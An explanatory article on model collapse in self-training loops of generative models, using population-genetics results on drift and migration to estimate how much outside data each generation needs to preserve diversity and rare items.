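# How much outside data a self-training loop needs to avoid degeneration

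## Self-training loops and why sampling alone makes them lose variety

A self-training loop is a sequence of models in which each one trains wholly or partly on the output of earlier ones. Each round of producing data with the current model and training the next is called a generation. Developers set up such loops on purpose when human-made data are scarce or expensive. Loops also arise by accident, because new crawls of the web now contain text that earlier models wrote. The practice is already common. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented pipelines for alignment, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, in which more than 98% of the data used to align leading models were synthetic.

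Self-training loops can degenerate over generations. The models may lose rare facts and unusual phrasings, move away from the data they started with, or end up repeating themselves. This is called model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in the performance of generative models as successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. The standard remedy is to add data that the loop did not make. Almost a century ago, population geneticists worked out much of the mathematics for estimating how much of this data each generation needs.

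Outside data are data whose content is determined by something other than the models in the loop, such as human writing, a physical measurement or the result of running a program. Let n be the number of model-made items in one generation's training set (the inherited samples) and m the number of outside items added to them (the outside count). The outside share is r = m/(n + m). For example, a training set of 950 model-written documents and 50 human-written ones has an outside share of 5%. Much of the argument over how much outside data is enough is about whether m or r matters more.

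What happens to old data also matters. Under replacement, developers discard the earlier data at each generation and train only on the new batch. Under accumulation, they keep all the earlier data and add the new batch to it, which changes the outcome enough to need separate treatment. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) also describes a hybrid, in which each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. The simplest and harshest case is a sealed loop, which is replacement with m = 0.

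### The first demonstration of collapse

The term "model collapse" and the best-known evidence for it come from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They define it as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, the events that were rare in the original data. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much smaller variance.

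Shumailov and colleagues trace degeneration to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. They regard finite sampling as the primary error, because a finite sample misrepresents the distribution it came from and may miss rare events altogether. A model may also be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The third error comes from biases in the training procedure, which would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

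Their language experiment used Meta's OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. The researchers then had the model continue every 64-token block of the training set with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next model on these continuations, a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole process five times with different random seeds. With no original text kept, the models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. In a variant that kept 10% of the original text, the models degraded only slightly.

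Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Repeated phrases were common but did not cause these changes, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repetition.

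This is good evidence that a loop without real data can degrade within a few generations, but weaker evidence about why. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so it favours common output even without sampling noise. According to the paper, the prompts also came from the original text at every generation, so a little outside information kept entering the loop. Isolating the effect of finite sampling requires removing both features.

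### Three criteria of a stable loop

Whether those models collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use. Three concern error: a catastrophic rise, any rise over training on real data, or a rise without limit. Under four others, a model collapses when the variance of its distribution shrinks to zero, whole modes vanish, rare events vanish, or invented data appear. The eighth concerns scaling laws, the rules by which error falls as data grow. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 preprint of the OPT experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is not collapse under the definition that requires unlimited growth. Differing definitions have also led research groups to disagree about the same result. One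 group found that an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off, and called this collapse, while another read the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened.

Three criteria matter most in deciding how much outside data is enough. Bounded error, the weakest, requires only that the gap between the models and the truth stop growing, at whatever level. Convergence requires that the gap shrink to zero as the amount of data rises. Parity, the strictest, requires that the models learn as fast as they would from the real data alone.

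An example from Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, shows how far apart these lie. Someone estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance 1 from n real observations. She draws n₁ synthetic observations from the fitted curve, re-estimates the mean from those alone, draws n₂ from the new fit, and so on. Every refit adds fresh randomness, and the expected squared error after T models is

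1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n₍T₋₁₎

Everything then depends on the synthetic sample sizes.

| Synthetic samples at generation t | Squared error in the long run | Bounded | Converges as n grows | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n every time | T/n, growing without limit | no | no | no |
| 100 × 2^t, whatever n is | 1/n + 1/100 | yes | no | no |
| n × 2^t | 2/n | yes | yes | no |
| none (real data only) | 1/n | yes | yes | yes |

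If generation t draws 100 × 2^t synthetic samples, the error never falls below 0.01, however much real data the loop started with. If it draws n × 2^t, where n is the number of real observations at the start, the error approaches zero as n grows. However, reaching a given accuracy then takes twice as many real observations as it would without the loop, and the synthetic batches grow about a millionfold over twenty generations. Xu and colleagues prove that, for unbiased estimators, the sample size must in general grow faster than linearly with the number of generations.

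Parity is even harder to achieve. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports theoretical work in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop larger training sets from bringing further improvement. Parity would therefore require almost the whole training set to be outside data, though a modest supply may be enough to keep error bounded. An estimate of how much outside data is enough means little unless the criterion is stated.

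All three criteria measure average error, which can behave differently from variety. Xu and colleagues also consider repeatedly re-estimating the variance of a bell curve from n samples. The expected squared error grows without limit, yet the probability that the fitted variance has fallen below any small threshold approaches 1. A few runs with enormous variance raise the average, while in nearly all the others the curve shrinks to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues find a related mismatch in a theorem by Shumailov and colleagues about bell curves, where the variance vanishes and the error diverges. The error diverges because the fitted mean drifts away from the original, not because the variance vanishes.

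We can measure variety by diversity, H, the probability that two random draws from a distribution differ. If variant i has frequency p_i, then H = 1 − Σp_i². Geneticists call this heterozygosity. It is zero when only one variant is left and close to 1 when there are many variants, each with a small frequency.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the sealed loop itself. Many of the alarming results assume that developers delete all their data after each generation and train the next model only on synthetic data, whereas real datasets keep growing and retain their human text. They are right that this assumption is unrealistic for forecasting, but the sealed loop is still the place to start because it isolates the effect that outside data must counteract.

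### Refitting to a sample is genetic drift

The simplest possible learner copies frequencies exactly. It stores a list of variants (words, facts, ways of answering a question) with a frequency for each. One generation of the sealed loop runs as follows.

1. The current model holds variant i at frequency p_i.
2. It produces n samples, each an independent draw. The number of samples that show variant i therefore follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p_i.
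3. The next model sets its frequency for variant i to that count divided by n.

The Wright-Fisher model, whose foundations Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher laid around 1930, is the standard model in population genetics of a population without selection or mutation. The population contains n copies of a gene, which comes in several variants, or alleles. Each of the n copies in the next generation is made from a parent copy picked at random, with replacement. The number of copies of an allele at frequency p_i is therefore binomial, with n trials and probability p_i, and the allele's new frequency is that number divided by n. This is the same procedure as in the self-training loop. Geneticists call the resulting random change drift. Gilestro notes that the population in a self-training loop is the training set, and the individuals are the samples in it, not the models.

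*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the equivalence for a loop that reproduces the frequencies of single words. A word's expected frequency in the next generation equals its current frequency, p, so no word systematically declines. Chance still moves the frequency up or down, with variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of words sampled. If developers replace only half of the corpus at each generation, the variance is a quarter as large.

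Researchers drew the connection to genetics before model collapse in language models became a concern. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, drew it for languages that pass from one learner to the next. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, treated a chain of learners, each of which fits a model to samples from its predecessor, as a generalised form of genetic drift. They compared it to flipping a biased coin, estimating the bias from the results, and flipping again with the estimated bias. None of the effects they describe would occur with infinite samples. They also found that two processes with memory, in which one symbol constrains the next, reached their end state markedly faster than the memoryless coin, so results about single words may not carry over to whole sentences. After model collapse became a research topic, others made the link again: Yoon, Hu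 and colleagues (2024) in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, and Riis and Gilestro (2026).

### How fast diversity falls

The expected loss of diversity takes only a few lines to derive. Draw two samples from the new model. Its frequencies are just the proportions in its n training samples, so this amounts to picking two entries from that list at random, with replacement. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same entry, and the two draws agree. Otherwise they land on different entries. Those entries were independent draws from the old model, and they differ with probability H_t, the old model's diversity. Hence

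E[H_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · H_t

and, starting from diversity H₀,

E[H_t] = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

Gilestro's simulations reproduce this formula to within 0.5%. Setting the factor (1 − 1/n)^t equal to one half gives a half-life of about 0.69n generations.

Expected diversity halves in about 139 generations when n = 200 and in about 693,000 when n = 1,000,000. Over ten generations, the small loop loses roughly 5% of its diversity and the large one loses 0.001%.

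In a loop of a few generations with large samples, drift removes very little overall diversity, so a marked drop must have another cause. Yoon and colleagues, for example, repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on its own pictures. Quality began to fall in the third generation, and two or three generations later the images were unrecognisable. With 500 images per generation, one of the sizes they tried, sampling noise would remove only about 1% of diversity in six generations. They point instead to the setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt, and liken its effect to selection. This is learner bias, a systematic error in copying, and its effect is calculated differently from that of sampling noise.

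The n in the formula must count the samples of the specific pattern being learned. A corpus of a million words may contain a given phrase only 200 times. The model then learns what follows that phrase from 200 samples, so the variety of continuations has a much shorter half-life than n = 1,000,000 would imply. Riis therefore expects distinctive phrases and the contexts that support them to disappear before individual words do, and more generic prose to replace them.

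### Why a lost variant does not return

If a variant is missing from one training sample by chance, it has frequency zero in the next model. That model never produces it, so every later training sample lacks it too. Drift keeps changing the frequencies of the remaining variants.

Every sealed loop of this kind eventually ends with a single variant at frequency 1 and all the others extinct. Each variant's frequency is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A martingale that stays within a fixed range must eventually settle down. A variant cannot settle at an intermediate frequency, because the variance of its next frequency, p(1 − p)/n, is above zero everywhere except at p = 0 and p = 1. Those two frequencies are absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo,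 Marsili and Roudi, 2025) uses the martingale argument to prove collapse for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the Ising model of magnetism.

By the same property, a variant that starts at frequency p₀ has an expected final frequency of p₀. Its final frequency can only be 0 or 1, so it takes over with probability p₀ and disappears with probability 1 − p₀. For example, an answer that makes up 1% of the original data has a 1% chance of becoming the only answer the loop gives and a 99% chance of disappearing. The original distribution sets these probabilities, but any single run ends with one variant and keeps no other information about that distribution.

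An item missing from a network's training sample can still reappear in its output, because many trained networks never assign a probability of exactly zero. Gilestro found that two kinds of sequence-generating network gave some probability to items missing from their training samples, which slowed the collapse. This does not recover the lost information, because the frequency of a reappearing item comes from the network's own bias. Spurious items survive in the same way.

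### Rare variants go first

The chance that a variant of frequency p is missing from a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. For a variant with one expected copy, so that p = 1/n, this is about 37% for any large n. A loop with a million samples per generation would take 693,000 generations to halve its diversity H, yet in the first generation it has about a 37% chance of losing any given word with one expected copy. Rare words can disappear this quickly while H falls slowly because H weights each variant by the square of its frequency, so rare variants barely affect it.

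Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, follow the loss over many generations. When n is large and a word has c copies in the original sample, with c small beside n, the chance that the word has gone after k generations is close to exp(−c · g_k). Here g₁ = 1 and each later value comes from the one before by g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k). The values fall roughly as 2/k. Working the formula through gives these chances of permanent loss:

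| Copies in the original sample | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The time it takes to lose a word is thus roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues checked their bounds on simple language models of the wikitext-2 corpus, with a million tokens per generation, and the bounds held even for models that take preceding words into account. They conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases should survive a very large number of rounds, provided the learner copies nearly as well as possible. But natural text also has many words and facts that occur only once or twice, and according to the table, within five generations a sealed loop loses most of those that occur only once.

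Benati and colleagues ask when the first variant disappears. They approximate each frequency as an independent random walk whose steps shrink as the frequency nears zero. In that approximation, variant i is extinct by generation τ with probability exp(−2np_i/τ), which agrees with the rate above. The probability that every variant is still present at generation τ is then the product of 1 − exp(−2np_i/τ) over all variants, which is the first-extinction law. For fixed starting frequencies, the average time to the first loss is proportional to n. This average matches an older result from population genetics, but the computation that result requires roughly doubles with each additional variant, so nobody could use it beyond a few dozen.

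In a simulation with 100 variants and a million samples per generation, the law predicted that the first variant would be lost after 46.4 generations on average, and the average over 1,000 runs was 45.6. The half-life of diversity at the same n is about 15,000 times longer. This gap depends on the starting frequencies, and the law implies that the rarest variants in this test began with only tens of copies among the million.

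Benati and colleagues then tested the law on a feed-forward network trained to predict sequences from a system with 30 states. They retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per generation, until one state had vanished from its long-run output. This took 311 generations on average over 100 repetitions, and the spread of the times matched the law, which has no adjustable parameters. The network was small and the task clean, and they do not claim that resampling is the only cause of collapse. But the close agreement suggests that, for a learner that copies faithfully, the starting frequencies and the sample size are enough to predict when permanent losses begin.

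## Migration against drift: why a small number of outside samples can be enough

Outside data can bring back a variant that a sealed loop would have lost for good. In the same way, migrants bring back gene variants that small, isolated groups of animals or plants have lost to drift. Population geneticists have found that the balance between drift and migration depends on how many migrants arrive and hardly at all on the size of the group that receives them. The same holds for a self-training loop that copies without bias, so a few outside samples per generation can maintain most of the source's diversity, even if each model also learns from millions of samples that its predecessor made.

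### Wright's island model

The result comes from the island model, which Wright introduced in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). The model has infinitely many groups of N individuals each, with no selection or mutation. In every generation, each group sends a fixed fraction of its members into a common pool and receives the same number back, drawn at random. Drift pushes the groups' gene frequencies apart, and migration pulls them back towards the common average. Because the pool averages over infinitely many groups, its gene frequencies never change, so each group in effect receives migrants from a constant outside source.

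The fixation index, F_ST, measures how far the groups have drifted apart. If an allele has average frequency p and its frequency varies between groups with variance σ², then

F_ST = σ² / [p(1 − p)]

The index is 0 when every group has the same frequency. It is 1 when every group has either fixed the allele or lost it, because the variance between groups then equals p(1 − p). F_ST is also the fraction of the pool's diversity that the average group lacks, so groups with an F_ST of 0.2 retain 80% of it on average.

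For diploid organisms such as humans, which carry two copies of each gene, Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, give the value at which drift and migration balance as

F_ST ≈ 1/(4Nm + 1)

In this formula, m is the fraction of each group that migrates, so Nm is the number of migrants per generation. For haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, the formula becomes 1/(2Nm + 1). A diploid migrant brings two copies, so in both cases F_ST is 1 divided by one more than twice the number of gene copies that arrive. A training sample is a single copy, so a self-training loop follows the haploid formula, with the outside count m in place of Nm.

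Lowe and Allendorf (2010), in *What can genetics tell us about population connectivity?*, illustrate the rule with a group of 1,000 that takes in 2.5% migrants and a group of 50 that takes in 50%. Both receive 25 immigrants per generation, so the formula gives them the same F_ST. However, Whitlock and McCauley recommend the formula only for migration rates below about 10%, which the second group far exceeds.

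### One migrant per generation

In a passage quoted in Vucetich and Waite's *Migration and inbreeding* (2001), Wright noted that chance fixation becomes likely only when the migrating fraction is below 1/(2N), which is "only one individual every other generation, regardless of the size of the subgroup". Lowe and Allendorf trace the modern rule of thumb to his later 1951 paper, which concluded that even one migrant per generation is enough to avoid the harmful effects of drift and inbreeding. The World Conservation Union has since used the rule in defining its categories of threatened species. One diploid migrant per generation gives an F_ST of 1/5, so each group keeps 80% of the pool's diversity. The equivalent in a self-training loop is two outside samples per generation.

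The rule was meant to limit the loss of variety within each group while letting the groups remain different from one another. Mills and Allendorf (1996), in *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management*, reviewed its theoretical basis and concluded that one migrant per generation is a desirable minimum but too few for many natural populations, so they recommended 1 to 10. By the formula, groups that receive this many migrants keep 80% to 98% of the pool's diversity.

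According to Lowe and Allendorf, one migrant per generation is enough for all groups to share the same alleles over long periods, but the frequencies of those alleles can still differ widely. Some biologists had wrongly taken the rule to mean that one migrant would make the frequencies similar everywhere. Keeping them nearly equal takes more than ten migrants per generation. Similarly, a few outside samples can keep a self-training loop from losing an answer without keeping that answer at the right frequency.

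### The equilibrium of a self-training loop

We can derive the loop's own equilibrium with the argument we used for the decay of diversity in a sealed loop, but there are more cases to count. The training list now holds n inherited samples and m outside samples, so two picks can form (n + m)² equally likely ordered pairs.

| Pair of picks | Number of pairs | Probability that they differ |
|---|---|---|
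| Two different inherited samples | n(n − 1) | H_t, the current model's diversity |
| One inherited and one outside sample | 2nm | H*, in the long run |
| Two different outside samples | m(m − 1) | H* |
| The same entry twice | n + m | 0 |

H* is the diversity of the source. In the second row, a mixed pair differs with probability 1 − Σp_i p*_i, where p_i is the frequency of variant i in the current model and p*_i is its frequency in the source. Each generation, the expected frequency of a variant moves a fraction m/(n + m) of the way toward its frequency in the source. In the long run, the expected frequency therefore equals p*_i, and the probability becomes 1 − Σ(p*_i)², which is H*.

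At equilibrium, expected diversity is the same before and after a generation. Adding up the rows gives

(n + m)² · H_eq = n(n − 1) · H_eq + [2nm + m(m − 1)] · H*

and solving for H_eq gives

H_eq = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

Gilestro stated this formula and checked it by simulation. He used 1,000 items with power-law frequencies and 200 inherited samples per generation, and ran 100 independent lineages with shares of outside data from zero to 40%. The simulated diversity matched the formula to within 0.5%.

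When m is much smaller than n, the numerator is close to 2nm and the denominator to n + 2nm. Every remaining term contains n, which cancels:

H_eq ≈ H* · 2m/(2m + 1)

The missing fraction is 1/(2m + 1), the haploid F_ST. The table applies the full formula to a small loop and to one with ten thousand times as many inherited samples. Its last column shows how many generations diversity takes to get halfway to its equilibrium, once the average frequencies match the source.

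| Outside count m | Inherited samples n | Outside share r | Source diversity kept | Generations to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 66.6% | 46 |
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 0.00005% | 66.7% | 462,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 95.1% | 7 |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 0.0005% | 95.2% | 66,000 |

In both the small loop and the large one, one outside sample per generation keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%. This holds even though the share of outside samples in each generation differs between the two loops by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

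One real document among two million can matter as much as one among two hundred, because enlarging the inherited sample dilutes the outside data but also reduces the noise that the outside data must correct. Suppose a variant has frequency x in the current model and p in the source, and each generation trains on n samples, m of them from outside. Sampling noise adds a variance of about x(1 − x)/n in each generation, while the outside samples close about m/n of the gap between x and p. Both quantities are inversely proportional to n, so the point at which they balance does not depend on n.

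The inherited samples also help preserve diversity. A model trained only on m outside samples would lack 1/m of the source's diversity, so ten samples would keep 90%. Adding a very large inherited sample raises this to 95%, because the inherited samples carry information from the outside samples of earlier generations. At equilibrium, the loop reproduces the source's frequencies about as accurately as a model trained directly on 2m + 1 outside samples.

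This satisfies bounded error, the weakest of the three criteria for a stable loop. It satisfies convergence only if m grows, because with m fixed some error remains however large n is. It falls far short of parity. After a thousand generations with ten outside samples each, the loop does about as well as a model trained on 21 real samples, while a developer who had saved all the outside samples could train a model on 10,000.

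### How slowly a large loop settles

Reaching equilibrium can take a very large number of generations, as the last column of the table shows. Each generation multiplies the remaining distance to equilibrium by n(n − 1)/(n + m)², so when m is much smaller than n, the distance halves about every 0.69n/(2m + 1) generations. Whitlock and McCauley raise the same difficulty for wild populations, many of which have not lived under their present conditions long enough to reach a balance between migration and drift.

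The delay is harmless for a large loop that starts from a good model, because drift is just as slow in a loop of that size. The equilibrium formula describes a floor that the loop would take many generations to reach, so it has little bearing on the next few models.

The delay matters more when the loop starts with the wrong frequencies. With ten outside samples per generation, a loop with 200 inherited samples takes about 14 generations to halve the error in its average frequencies, while a loop with two million takes about 139,000. The speed of correction therefore depends on the share of samples that come from outside, even though the diversity the loop keeps in the end depends on their number.

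### What one outside data point can do

Jangjoo and colleagues extended their analysis of exponential families to loops in which each generation includes some outside data. They found that a single outside data point in each generation can be enough to prevent collapse, even as the number of inherited samples goes to infinity. One extra data point among a million has no noticeable effect on a single estimate, but in a loop a point is added in every generation and the effects accumulate.

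Their argument concerns the stationary distribution, which describes how often the loop visits each possible model after it has settled down. Let θ stand for the model's parameters. When n is large, the density of the stationary distribution is proportional to

prior(θ)² · exp(−2m · D(θ))

D(θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the source to the model, which measures how badly the model accounts for the source's data and is zero only when the two match. The prior is a preference for some parameter values over others that the developer builds into the learner. Plain maximum-likelihood fitting has no prior, so the first factor drops out. If m is also zero, the expression is the same for every θ, which cannot be a proper distribution when the parameters are unbounded, and the loop collapses. With m = 1, the expression's total over all θ can be finite, in which case the loop settles into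 a steady pattern of fluctuation.

Jangjoo and colleagues tested this on the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a set of spins that point up or down. One simulation used ten spins that did not influence one another, so the model had only one parameter to learn, the tendency to point up. Each generation trained on 50 configurations from the previous model plus one outside configuration, which had two spins up and eight down. The loop never collapsed over ten million generations, and the parameter's distribution closely matched the prediction.

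Counting this as one outside sample is a little misleading. Each configuration contains ten spins that all bear on the same parameter, so the single data point is equivalent to ten outside samples of a yes-or-no outcome. It also had to contain both outcomes. If all ten of its spins had pointed up in every generation, the loop would have ended with every spin up, because the outside data would have added no diversity.

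A second example is a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls in an hour. The sealed loop's estimate of the mean eventually reaches zero and stays there. With one outside observation per generation, the estimate instead fluctuates around the true mean, with a variance of half the true mean.

A prior can sometimes stop a collapse without any outside data. A bell-shaped prior did so in the Ising model, but an exponential prior did not in the Poisson model. Even when it works, a prior is a poor substitute for outside data. Under the formula, the stationary distribution with m = 0 is the square of the prior, so the loop keeps varying but retains no information about the source.

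### Rare permanent loss, frequent large swings

A model with only two outcomes shows what life at equilibrium looks like. Let p be the true frequency of the first outcome and x its frequency in the current model. Without a prior, the factor exp(−2m · D) is proportional to

x^(2mp) · (1 − x)^(2m(1−p))

This is a density for the parameter θ = ln[x/(1 − x)]. Converting it into a density for x itself means dividing by x(1 − x), which lowers each exponent by one:

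density of x ∝ x^(2mp − 1) · (1 − x)^(2m(1−p) − 1)

This is the Beta distribution with parameters 2mp and 2m(1 − p). Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/(2m + 1), which agrees with the equilibrium formula.

This result is already known in genetics. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* (Wright, 1942) derives a general formula for gene frequencies under mutation, migration, selection and drift. Without selection and mutation, the formula reduces to a Beta distribution with parameters 4Nmp and 4Nm(1 − p). Nm diploid migrants bring 2Nm gene copies, so this is the same distribution as the one above.

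If the source gives each of two answers half the time, the Beta distribution describes how far the model's frequency for one of them strays from one half.

| Outside count m | Source diversity kept | Range that holds the model's frequency 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 29% to 71% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 48% to 52% |

With one outside sample per generation, the distribution of an answer's frequency is flat, so the model is as likely to give that answer about 5% of the time as about 50% of the time. This matches the borderline Wright gave in 1931, one diploid migrant every other generation, which brings in one gene copy per generation on average. With fewer outside samples, the model spends most generations giving that answer almost always or almost never.

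Preventing collapse here means preventing the permanent loss of answers. An answer that vanishes from the model can return because the source will eventually supply it again. Until then, the answer's frequency in the model may be far from its frequency in the source. Even when the loop keeps 95% of the source's diversity, an answer that should appear half the time can drift to 30% or 70%, because diversity changes little when two answers are about equally common. Rarer answers spend much longer near zero frequency and need more outside samples.

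Wright thought such swings were useful in nature. His 1942 paper described groups with 4Nm between 1 and 10, equivalent to 0.5 to 5 outside samples per generation, as differing considerably by chance without coming close to fixation. He argued that, among many such groups, a few might find better combinations of genes by chance and spread them through the species. A developer who runs a single loop gets only one of these chance outcomes, so an average over many loops is less reassuring.

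### When the small number is too small

Conservation biologists have spent decades finding exceptions to the one-migrant rule. Whitlock and McCauley conclude that real populations probably violate many of the island model's assumptions, because groups differ in size, neighbours exchange more migrants than distant groups do, and whole groups die out and start again. They also find that an F_ST measured in the wild seldom gives an accurate estimate of the number of migrants. A later study of habitat barriers, *Population demographics influence genetic responses to fragmentation* (2017), also urges caution with rules of thumb.

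Some of these objections matter less for self-training loops. A developer sets n and m directly, so doesn't have to infer the number of migrants from its effects, and can draw outside samples at random, without the geographic barriers that restrict natural migration. Other objections still apply, and they show the conditions a loop must meet before a small number of outside samples is enough.

First, the source must stay fixed. The island model guarantees this by assuming infinitely many groups, but a few small groups that exchange migrants only with one another lose variety together. For example, *Metapopulation effective size and conservation genetic goals for the Fennoscandian wolf* (Laikre, Olsson and colleagues, 2016) reports that Scandinavia's roughly 400 wolves descend from five founders and are, on average, as inbred as the offspring of siblings. European Union guidelines recommend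 one migrant per generation between wolf populations. Laikre and colleagues calculated that, at current local population sizes, this would give the wolves of the wider region an effective size of about 250, half the target for long-term survival. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate. Immigration from a large population in north-western Russia could help, but it would take 5 to 10 breeding immigrants per generation, along with more migration within the region.

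The equivalent mistake in machine learning is to treat another model's output as outside data when that model is also learning from the loop. Such models can restore a variant that one of them has lost, but not one that all of them have lost. In Gilestro's simulations, once a lineage's own collapsed output became its new reference, the lineage never recovered the missing items.

The outside samples must also come from the source. If a developer adds ten supposedly human documents per generation and five of them are the loop's own output, the true outside count is five, and the loop keeps 91% of the diversity instead of 95%. A skewed outside sample biases the loop, because in the long run the loop's average frequencies equal those of the outside data, however small the outside share. Ten documents per generation from a single website would slowly pull the loop's output towards that website's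 content.

A real outside sample helps only if the model learns from it. Laikre and colleagues report that 18 more wolves reached Scandinavia between 1983, when the population was founded, and 2012, but only three of them bred. The other 15 added no genes to the population, just as a real document adds nothing to a model if a quality filter discards it before training.

The formula also assumes that the inherited samples are independent draws. Wild populations usually drift faster than expected for their size, because some animals leave many offspring and others leave none. Whitlock and McCauley put the effective size of a typical population at about a tenth of the number of animals, with wide variation between species. Vucetich and Waite (2001) found that, at that ratio, the number of migrants needed to hold inbreeding at 0.2 rises from 4 to 8 as a population grows from 9 to 60 animals.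 Fluctuations in population size increase the number needed further. In *Is one migrant per generation sufficient*, Vucetich and Waite (2000) examined 44 animal populations and found that about 60% fluctuated enough to need more than 10 immigrants per generation, and about a quarter enough to need more than 20.

Repetition has the same effect on a training set. Suppose two million inherited samples consist of 200,000 independent outputs, each repeated ten times. Sampling noise depends on the number of independent outputs, so it is ten times stronger than the size of the dataset suggests. The pull of the outside samples still depends on their share of all two million. Ten outside samples that appear once each then preserve about two thirds of the diversity instead of 95%, the same as one outside sample would in a dataset without repeats. The number of outside samples needed is ten times larger,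 but it still does not grow with the size of the dataset.

The last premise is that copying is unbiased, which corresponds to the absence of selection in the island model. Sampling noise weakens as n grows, so a fixed number of outside samples can offset it. Learner bias does not weaken in this way, so a number that would be ample against drift alone can be too small when the learner is biased.

### There is no safe threshold

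The curve 2m/(2m + 1) rises smoothly from zero towards 1, with no value of m at which a loop switches from collapsing to safe. To keep a fraction k of the source's diversity, a large loop needs

m = k / [2(1 − k)]

outside samples per generation. Keeping 90% takes 4.5 on average, keeping 99% takes about 50 and keeping 99.9% takes about 500. Each tenfold reduction in the missing diversity costs about ten times as many outside samples, and no finite number removes the loss entirely.

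Gilestro concludes that a quoted threshold for real data reflects a choice about how much diversity to keep, not a property of the system. In his own simulations, loops kept 95% of the source's diversity when outside data made up about 5% or more of the training set. That 5% is not a general requirement, because it was just ten samples in a training set of about 200. The same ten samples would be 0.0005% of a training set of two million.

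Lowe and Allendorf make the same point about wildlife, finding no level of migration at which the harm from inbreeding stops. The number of migrants they recommend depends on the purpose. One migrant every ten generations can be enough to spread a strongly advantageous gene through a species, one per generation greatly reduces the harm from inbreeding, and keeping gene frequencies similar across populations takes more than ten per generation. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to keep the common ways of answering a question can manage with far fewer outside samples than one who needs the model to give each answer at the right frequency.

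## The budget for rare knowledge

A loop can keep almost all of its source's diversity and still lose most of the source's distinct items. Suppose a source has 100 common items, each with a frequency of 0.9%, and 1,000 rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Its diversity H is 0.992. If every rare item disappears and the common ones take over their share, H falls only to 0.990. The loop has lost 1,000 of its 1,100 items but only 0.2% of its diversity, because H gives rare items little weight.

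The ten outside samples per generation that keep 95% of a source's diversity therefore provide almost no guarantee that obscure facts or seldom-used skills will survive. Whether each fact or skill survives requires a separate calculation.

### The chance that a rare item arrives

A batch of m outside samples misses an item of frequency p with probability (1 − p)^m, which is very close to e^(−mp) when p is small. The chance that the batch contains at least one copy is therefore

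1 − e^(−mp)

The exponent mp is the expected number of copies. If p = 1/10,000, a batch of 10,000 samples contains one copy on average, but some batches contain two or three and 37% contain none, so the item has a 63% chance of appearing in any one generation. Raising that chance to 95% takes a batch of about 30,000 samples, and raising it to 99% takes about 46,000. Gilestro concludes that the budget depends on the rarest item a developer refuses to lose.

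Covering many rare items at once takes more samples than covering one. Of 1,000 items at this frequency, a batch of 10,000 samples misses about 368, and a batch of 30,000 misses about 50. It takes about 69,000 samples to reduce the expected number of missing items to one.

### Why one expected copy is a minimum

Gilestro calls 1/p a lower bound on the budget, because a copy that arrives can still be lost. When m is much smaller than n, one copy gives the item a frequency of about 1/n in the next model, so the next n inherited samples have a 37% chance of not containing it. In his simulations, the rarest items were the last to recover.

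A single copy also restores very little of the item's original frequency. If a lost item originally made up 1 in 10,000 samples, one copy in a loop with 20 million inherited samples brings it back at 1 in 20 million, which is 2,000 times too low. With 10,000 outside samples per generation, the item's average frequency takes about 1,400 generations to get halfway back to its original level.

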